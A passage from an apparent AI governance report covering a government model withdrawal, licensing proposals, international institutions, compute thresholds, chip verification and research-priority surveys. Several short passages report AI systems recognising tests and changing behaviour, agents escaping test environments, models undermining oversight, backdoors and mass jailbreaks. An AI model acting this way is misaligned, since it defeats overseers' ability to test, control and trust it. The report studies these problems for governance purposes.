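The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. Export law covers foreigners inside the United States only if there is a "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its parameters or source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same regulations exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer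 can reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. The administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access, or hold back a model while a favoured competitor released its own. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that nobody outside the process knows which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework,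 according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited for approval. Cato and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) use almost the same phrase. Critics with very different politics therefore agree about what the government has built, but they disagree on the remedy, so it is useful to compare designs.

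### What other designs would have changed

A statute would probably have made the largest difference. It could have specified who may block a model, on what evidence and for how long. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. Officials might still have withdrawn Fable on 12 June under such a law, but they would have had to give reasons that a judge could test.

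Licensing before release would have moved the argument to the days before 9 June, when a refusal would have delayed customers instead of cutting them off. The argument would still have continued, because people keep finding jailbreaks after release. A licensing body would therefore need the power to suspend licences and a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspension. The industry had no such standard in June. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

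The eventual fix was an additional filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A supervisor who already knew the company's systems could have required this narrower remedy while the model stayed available. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and officials who distrusted the company could have used supervisory discretion to order the same withdrawal. The benefit of that discretion therefore depends on which officials hold it and whether courts can check them.

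Private auditors would have done more to improve the evidence about Fable's safeguards than to improve the administration's decision. UK AISI and several private organisations had already tested the safeguards, but the administration had no duty to consider their findings. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier companies to hire one, though the companies could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

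The number of agencies mattered too. The June order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and several other offices consult. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal but had little influence on the decision, even though its own parent department formally made it. A single agency that both tested models and ruled on them would find it harder to overlook its own results. It would also be easier for a president to control, as the removal of CAISI's head suggests. Congress could get much of the benefit at less risk by keeping the testers separate and requiring the decision-maker to respond to their findings in writing.

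### Lessons from older international bodies

The June order cut off users in every other country, and their governments had no formal say. National law often has effects abroad. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends that Britain plan for these effects, for example by setting rules that foreign developers choose to adopt. Other researchers want new international bodies and look to older ones for guidance.

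The most common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and its inspectors check that they don't divert material to weapons. Designers of AI institutions draw on both this exchange of help for inspection and the use of technical inspectors who work for no single government. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence.

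The comparison with nuclear inspections fails on an important point, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to begin with the countries that lead in AI. Nuclear material is also scarce and hard to hide, while a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. AI chips are a closer counterpart to uranium, so work on treaty verification concentrates on them. Nuclear inspectors can raise an alarm but can't force a state to stop, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

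Intelsat is a model for building a technology jointly. Eleven countries founded this satellite organisation in 1964, with votes in proportion to investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes and accepted a smaller share under the permanent agreements of 1973. A leading country can therefore start an international project quickly, keep control at first and offer its partners more influence later. But a communications network becomes more useful to its leader as others join, while a country that shares advanced AI could lose a military advantage. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, and a rival AI project could be far more dangerous than a second satellite network.

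The history of the United Nations Charter suggests that early planning can make negotiations faster. American officials began planning during the Second World War, so governments had a detailed draft to negotiate over when they met in San Francisco in 1945, and they finished in about two months. To secure the great powers' participation, the Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto, which has often paralysed the Council since. A devastating war had also made the victors allies, and no comparable event has brought today's AI powers together. Six weeks after the signing, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Charter contains no provision for nuclear weapons, and the separate plan to control them failed.

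### The UN and the Paris Call

Current international efforts are much more modest. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises evidence in an annual report and does not prescribe policy. It can give governments a shared account of the facts, but it can't inspect a company or require access to a model.

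On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His call left open who would do the overseeing and what they could demand.

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a flaw in one company's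 model may exist in another's. The Call is weak as a system of oversight because it leaves out the two leading AI powers and gives no one the authority to decide when testing is appropriate.

### Designing before a crisis

One obvious objection to this design work is that it is useless while governments lack the will to apply it. CAISI had the expertise in June, but the White House did not listen, and a better organisational structure would not have changed that. The problem is harder for international bodies, because rival states may not cooperate at all.

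One argument for preparing in advance is that political will can arrive suddenly, and officials then use whatever tools are available. In June the American government decided within days that it had to stop a model. It had no suitable law, so it turned to export controls, which the White House had not previously considered for this purpose, according to Cato. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold, who makes the same point about incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a planned government response in place before the next major incident.

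This reply supports some projects better than others. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing tasks into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it should move or gain new powers. A draft emergency power with time limits and court review would also be easy to take up after a scare. The case for working out the voting rules of a world AI agency is weaker, because those rules would depend heavily on which countries lead and what they fear when negotiations begin. For such bodies, a few adaptable drafts and a trained group of negotiators are probably more useful than one finished charter.

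## Governing AI through computing power

Researchers in compute governance study how governments could influence AI development through the production, sale, location or use of AI chips. Inspectors from national regulators or international agencies need evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word, and the chips can provide some of it because they are physical objects in large buildings.

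Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for this approach by comparing compute with data, algorithms and skilled people. Chips are detectable because frontier training needs thousands of them together. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are also excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

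Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, very few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the processors that do most AI work in data centres.

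These properties could help governments in three ways. Governments would gain visibility if cloud companies reported very large training runs, or if an international registry recorded where chips go. They could influence allocation, meaning who gets to build what, by giving computing time to public-interest projects or to work on defences. They could improve enforcement by denying chips to developers that break the rules. Sastry and colleagues present these as possibilities and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

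Rules on how people use AI can't fully replace these powers, because a frontier model is easiest to notice while its developer is training it. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips.

The same powers could let a government spy on companies, leak their secrets or decide who may compete. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer hardware, use controls only against harms too large to compensate for afterwards, review the rules at least once a year and allow court challenges. Regulators would lose little by exempting consumer hardware, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

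### How a compute threshold works

Existing laws mostly use compute in a more modest way, to decide which models they cover. For a standard language model, a short formula gives the approximate compute of a training run:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

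Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but well below California's threshold of 10^26. A model of this size would therefore face the EU's extra duties, unless its developer successfully contested the presumption, but would fall outside California's law.

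The European Commission (2025) added an annex on counting training compute to its guidelines for developers. In one example, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. This is just under 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

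In a second example, based on hardware use, a developer that used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours performed 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed. The two methods draw on different records, so a regulator can use one to check the other.

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, gives several reasons to prefer training compute to a capability score. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so they can put security in place in time. Cost rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a threshold spares universities and small companies that cannot afford to reach it. Heim treats crossing a threshold as a trigger for closer evaluation, not as proof that a model is dangerous.

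A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share used for training, and divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts from April 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets.

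| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals don't directly measure a regulator's workload. They include models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States, and the database behind them leaves out some less prominent models. Growth in the number of models also matters less where duties fall on companies, as the heaviest duties in the American state laws do, because a company that releases five models can use one safety framework for all of them.

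Regulators could respond by raising the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that would halve the number of models covered by 2028.

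Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. In the median forecast, a law covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit an office with a fixed number of staff. But a model that needed scrutiny one year could fall outside the law two years later because other companies had trained larger ones, even though it was no safer.

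### The three tasks of verification

All these thresholds rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures. A domestic regulator can often manage without one, because it can demand documents and fine a company that lies. Rival states have no such power over each other, so an agreement between them would need much stronger verification.

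Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided verification into three tasks.

- **Watching declared sites.** Inspectors and cameras monitor the data centres that each state has disclosed. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. If they can't settle a doubt, they can have the power cut.
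- **Tracking new chips.** Inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This is practical because there are so few suppliers. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.
- **Finding undeclared sites.** Governments use satellites, electricity records, company documents and whistleblowers to look for chips that nobody has disclosed.

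Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the threshold falls. Inspectors who watch declared sites or track new chips already know about the hardware, so a lower threshold mostly gives them more work. But it makes undeclared sites harder to identify, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a study in which image-classification software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

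Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributable to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. However, inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and a public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

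Whether this is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals ban training runs above a compute limit: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 30% of their peak speed, the rate that Sastry and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but about 39 days to reach 10^25 and four days to reach 10^24. Satellites would therefore work well for supporting a ban at 10^27, while a ban at 10^24 would depend much more on records and informants. Two of the eight proposals include no measures for finding undeclared sites.

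The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a state might hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in that case. They also leave out the politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after someone discovered a violation.

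If chip tracking works, governments have to search for undeclared sites only once, when they join the agreement, because no new chips can reach those sites afterwards. That is a good reason to begin tracking before any treaty exists, since each chip sold without a record adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.

### Mechanisms in the hardware

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. Ansari, a computer scientist, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how close each is to being ready for use. Some have versions at more than one stage of readiness.

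| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records; software that recognises AI training from power and network use; site inspections |
| Near-term engineering | Identity checks on large cloud customers; a chip registry; locating chips by the timing of their signals |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof of training; off-switches built into chips |
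| Speculative | Training runs that can start only after several parties have each given cryptographic approval |

Locating chips is one of the cheaper ideas for governing AI through computing power. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

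Counting operations on the chip would allow a direct check of whether a compute threshold has been crossed. In one design, each chip has an allowance that shrinks as it computes, and the chip stops working when the allowance reaches zero unless it receives a new licence. H100s already contain counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

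Proof of training would let inspectors check a training run after it has finished. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks a stretch of the run, repeats it, and checks whether the first copy leads to the second. Because the developer would have to show someone its data and parameters, one proposal has both sides do the checking on a neutral computer cluster that they trust. Researchers have not yet developed a version of proof of training that is both provably secure and efficient.

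Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. Counting operations, proof of training and built-in off-switches all need more research. For mechanisms on the chip, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If development began today, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, governments may have lost the leverage to require such chips, since that leverage depends on a few companies making nearly all AI chips. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and export controls give it a further reason to do so.

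The ratings come from published work, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious view, so private prototypes may be further along. Site inspections are an important exception to his finding, because they are ready now and existing arms-control treaties rely on them. States willing to let inspectors into their data centres could therefore sign an agreement without waiting for special chips. Better hardware matters most where states refuse inspections, because it could confirm compliance while revealing much less.

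Ansari argues that the chips do not have to prevent tampering as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, which is also the standard for nuclear inspections.

Engineers can do less about the political objection. Whoever issues the licences for an off-switch could disable another country's AI industry, so countries that import chips would have good reason to refuse. One answer is to require approval from a majority of a defined group of governments. But nobody has designed such a system in detail, and governments outside the group would probably still object.

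### Where training compute misleads

Other objections concern how well compute measures a model's abilities. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compute was a reasonable proxy when the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since added reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems step by step and can greatly improve its abilities with little compute.

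Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. With reasoning training and longer reasoning before answering, the score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published these details, so the compute figure and the assumption that o1 was built from GPT-4o are informed guesses.

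Some of this gain came from inference, the computing that a model does when someone uses it. Inference doesn't count towards a training threshold, and neither do tools such as web search, which can make the same model much more useful. Two companies could therefore offer products with very different abilities built on models trained with the same amount of compute.

This is a problem for the EU's rules on companies that modify other companies' models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes a model, and that the guidelines' suggested test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. If another company had turned GPT-4o into o1, it would probably have used well under a third of GPT-4o's training compute. The test is only indicative,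 so regulators could still look at the result, but they would have learned little from the compute figure.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, causes a similar difficulty because the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the EU has partly addressed this problem by having regulators also count the compute used to train the original model when they decide whether a distilled model is general-purpose.

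Better algorithms are a harder problem for compute thresholds. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could match Llama 3.1-405B with less than 10^25 FLOP about 15 months after its release, so a threshold fixed at that level would cover the original model but not the equally capable newer one.

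Strict limits on compute might slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett tested this idea on 36 innovations used in the pre-training of Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute each one took to develop, and which would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about a millionth of the compute that Meta later used for Llama 3.1-405B.

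Barnett gave each innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations may not amount to half of the progress. He also counted only published experiments. Including failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would raise the total, so caps might have slowed the work more than his figures suggest. But researchers under a cap would also have tried to use less computing power, which could have reduced the slowdown.

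Innovations have also required more and more compute to develop. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical one will take around 1,000 H100s, and a cap near that level could then have a larger effect. Barnett favours trading some speed in AI progress for safety, but he concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Training spread over many sites also weakens rules based on the size of a single cluster. Some dangerous models may need little compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Sastry and colleagues accept that rules for large clusters can't reliably reach small specialised models, and that governments will need other policies for them.

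### What compute can still do

These objections are strongest against a threshold that regulators treat as a measurement of danger, and weaker against one they use as a first filter. Epoch AI sets out the problems but still expects the most advanced abilities to appear in the models that use the most compute. If crossing a threshold leads only to an evaluation, including a harmless model wastes some staff time. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake, so regulators also need a way to bring in models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of how much compute it used.

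As inference uses more computing power, thresholds based on training compute become less effective, but chips could become more important to governance. Serving an advanced model to millions of people takes thousands of chips in data centres, and so does letting a model think for a long time about many problems at once. A registry of who owns large clusters would remain informative even if training compute stopped predicting a model's ability. The main gap is in research, where Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute, such as a rule for when a company's total capacity to run models should require supervision.

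Sastry and colleagues suggest that, because algorithms keep improving, compute governance may delay the wide availability of an ability rather than prevent it. If compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^24 about four years later, which is low enough to make undeclared training very hard to find. Governments could use those years to prepare, for instance by having the largest models find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. The value of the delay depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers, which Sastry and colleagues leave open for each kind of ability.

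Researchers also ask how much secrecy a state must give up to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and which rules would drive companies to countries with weaker ones. Pilot projects could answer part of the first question without waiting for a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could verify a limit on testing. Two governments could run a similar trial in a single data centre, using an ordinary training run that neither minds the other seeing.

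## Building tools to test AI systems and check compliance

Many AI rules depend on what a finished model can do, which data went into it and whether its safeguards work. Counting chips can show an inspector roughly how large a training run was, but not these facts. Researchers in technical AI governance develop the analysis and tools that could establish them.

The main argument for this work is that a government can't enforce a requirement nobody knows how to check. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, including tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) found little clarity about how to do this reliably, and for some risks no evaluation existed. Several governments have also taken up watermarks, which are signals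 in AI-generated content that people can't perceive but a detector can find. It was unclear whether existing watermarks would achieve what those governments wanted, or would keep working as AI improved.

Research of this kind also has to start early, because a dependable test may take years to develop, while a legislature can pass a law in months. Illinois has already ordered annual audits from 2028, although there is no settled method for carrying them out. People who disagree about policy can often use the same tool. For example, a licensing office, a private auditor and a treaty inspector would all benefit from a way to examine a model without being able to steal it.

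Technical AI governance overlaps with AI safety, but safety engineers try to make a system behave well, while technical AI governance helps other people find out whether it does.

### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by capacity, meaning what people who govern AI need to be able to do, and by target. The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Four of the six capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) apply to each target separately, which gives 16 combinations. The other two, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, span all four targets.

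| Capacity | What it involves | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating a system's abilities, risks and effects on society | How can testers tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely failed to show it? |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models, data and usage records while protecting privacy | How can auditors examine a model closely without being able to copy it? |
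| Verification | Checking a specific claim about a system | How can a developer prove which data it used to train a model? |
| Security | Protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse | How can a developer release a model that resists retraining for harmful purposes? |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and legal duties into technical procedures | Which measurable requirements would express a goal such as fairness? |
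| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development, use and effects change | How can officials map the supply chain behind an AI system? |

The assessment problem is hard partly because no one can try every input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible prompts only 20 tokens long is:

50,257^20 ≈ 10^94

An AI model can receive far too many different inputs for testers to try them all, so they have to guess where trouble is likely and search there. Testing can show that a model is capable of a harmful behaviour, but it can't rule out harmful behaviours that the testers didn't find.

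Verification means checking a developer's claim, for example that it trained a model on a particular dataset. Inspectors can check some such claims by repeating parts of the training run, but Reuel and colleagues point out that a developer could still slip in a small amount of harmful data. That may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The method also fails when the developer doesn't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This limitation matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning.

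Solving some of these problems can make others harder to solve. For example, if the maintainers of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images, deleted the links to abusive images, anyone could find those links by comparing the old and new versions. A method for hiding deletions would prevent this, but developers could also use it to hide other changes to their data. Similarly, giving researchers more access to a model can make it easier to steal. Reuel and colleagues don't expect a single system of governance to use every solution.

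### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers many of the same topics, but it aims to find priorities that specialists share across countries. It draws on the *International AI Safety Report* and other reviews of research needs, and was revised through several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, many of them at a meeting on 18 and 19 May. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Singapore AISI notes that they took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit their employers or governments to working on these priorities. It is still good evidence that specialists in rival countries see similar technical problems.

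The agenda has four pillars. Risk assessment estimates how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers how to specify, build and check a trustworthy system. Control covers ways to monitor and intervene in existing AI systems. Societal resilience became a separate pillar in 2026, because rising misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

Singapore AISI calls three priorities critical in light of the past year:

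- **Growing misuse.** Research should help prevent and contain cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and biological and chemical misuse.
- **Open-weight models.** These are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and users can remove their safeguards.
- **Models that undermine oversight.** Researchers need tests and controls that still work when a model tries to evade them, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

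The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and excludes policy research. This probably made agreement easier, since American and Chinese contributors could agree that a test needs improving without agreeing on who should have to take it. But legislators will not learn from it which companies to regulate or what should happen when a model fails a test.

### Which problems have moved since 2024

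The Consensus also shows how some of the problems Reuel and colleagues described have changed. The clearest progress has been in giving evaluators access to models. In 2024 it was unclear whether technical tools could allow close inspection of a model while protecting the developer's secrets. Singapore AISI now reports that researchers know how to build secure facilities for this. Ideally, the evaluator could not copy the model's parameters and the developer could not see which tests the evaluator ran. Researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs, and companies have been slow to adopt what is already possible.

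Some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes them harder to assess. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Claude 4.6, the model stated so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence about the model's real behaviour. This weakens laws that require a model to pass a safety test, because such laws depend on the model behaving the same way afterwards. Possible remedies include removing the cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it.

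Evaluators might get around this problem by examining a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. In 2024, such evaluations were largely untested in practice. Some developers now use them alongside other tests, but it is still unclear how often they reveal more than simpler methods do.

Security remains a weakness. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from open-weight models. Developers have to decide to do this before training begins, so it can't help with models they have already released.

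Ecosystem monitoring now also has to cover how AI companies use AI internally. Developers use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, without outside oversight, and increasingly let AI systems do part of the safety checking. Regulators who look only at released products would miss both practices.

### Ranking the work

The Consensus names so many worthwhile projects that a funder with a fixed budget would struggle to choose between them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank technical research areas for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The list left out governance research.

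Respondents rated only areas they knew. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the top five areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

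| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
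| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited many respondents because they had published on the listed topics, so some may have favoured their own work.

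Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom. Finding abilities that earlier tests had missed received the most ratings, 16, and still scored above 4 for both importance and tractability. Some security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controls on who can access a model, for example, scored 4.75 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless recommend such work, through larger programmes lasting two to five years.

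In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) made a similar attempt for security alone. Most of them work at the research organisation RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They consulted more than 20 experts. They used five interviews to help draw up an initial list of projects, then 14 people at a workshop added to it and rated each project's importance, and seven others estimated the effort involved. They chose the agenda's 18 priority areas from separate rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness.

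The most important project was a national deterrence strategy, which would set out how the United States would respond if another state stole or sabotaged its AI systems. The most cost-effective was an open collection of security tools, guidance and training materials. The rankings differ because of this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

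The "+ 1" stands for the proposed new project. If nine teams already work on a problem, the formula gives a tenth team one-tenth of the credit.

The deterrence strategy scored 46.89 for importance and 0.18 for cost-effectiveness, while the resource collection scored 8.75 and 2.29. Dividing each importance score by the matching cost-effectiveness score gives the bottom half of the formula:

- deterrence strategy: 46.89 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 260
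- resource collection: 8.75 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 4

The strategy was therefore about five times as important as the resource collection, but its combined penalty for effort and existing work was almost 70 times as large. The strategy would need agreement among several government departments and the intelligence agencies, and no office is currently responsible for securing that agreement. A small team could start the resource collection on its own.

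The importance ranking also depends on an unusual scale. Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Some of the original marks can be worked out from the published figures. The deterrence strategy averaged 4.0, with 5s from four of its nine raters. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, averaged 4.4, with 5s from four of eleven. It came fourth, behind the deterrence strategy, despite its higher original average.

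Methods for auditing the security of AI companies ranked eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness, so they are an unusually good choice for a funder unsure which ranking to trust. Irregular sells these methods. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several recommendations could expand the company's market, that its staff helped design the study, and that two of those staff are co-founders with equity in the company. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND's reviewers knew about these interests and had no financial stake of their own.

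The disclosures are a reason to be cautious about the details, but probably not about the general need for audits, because workshop participants from several sectors set the importance scores and the Singapore contributors independently describe AI auditing as immature.

### Tying an AI agent to an accountable person

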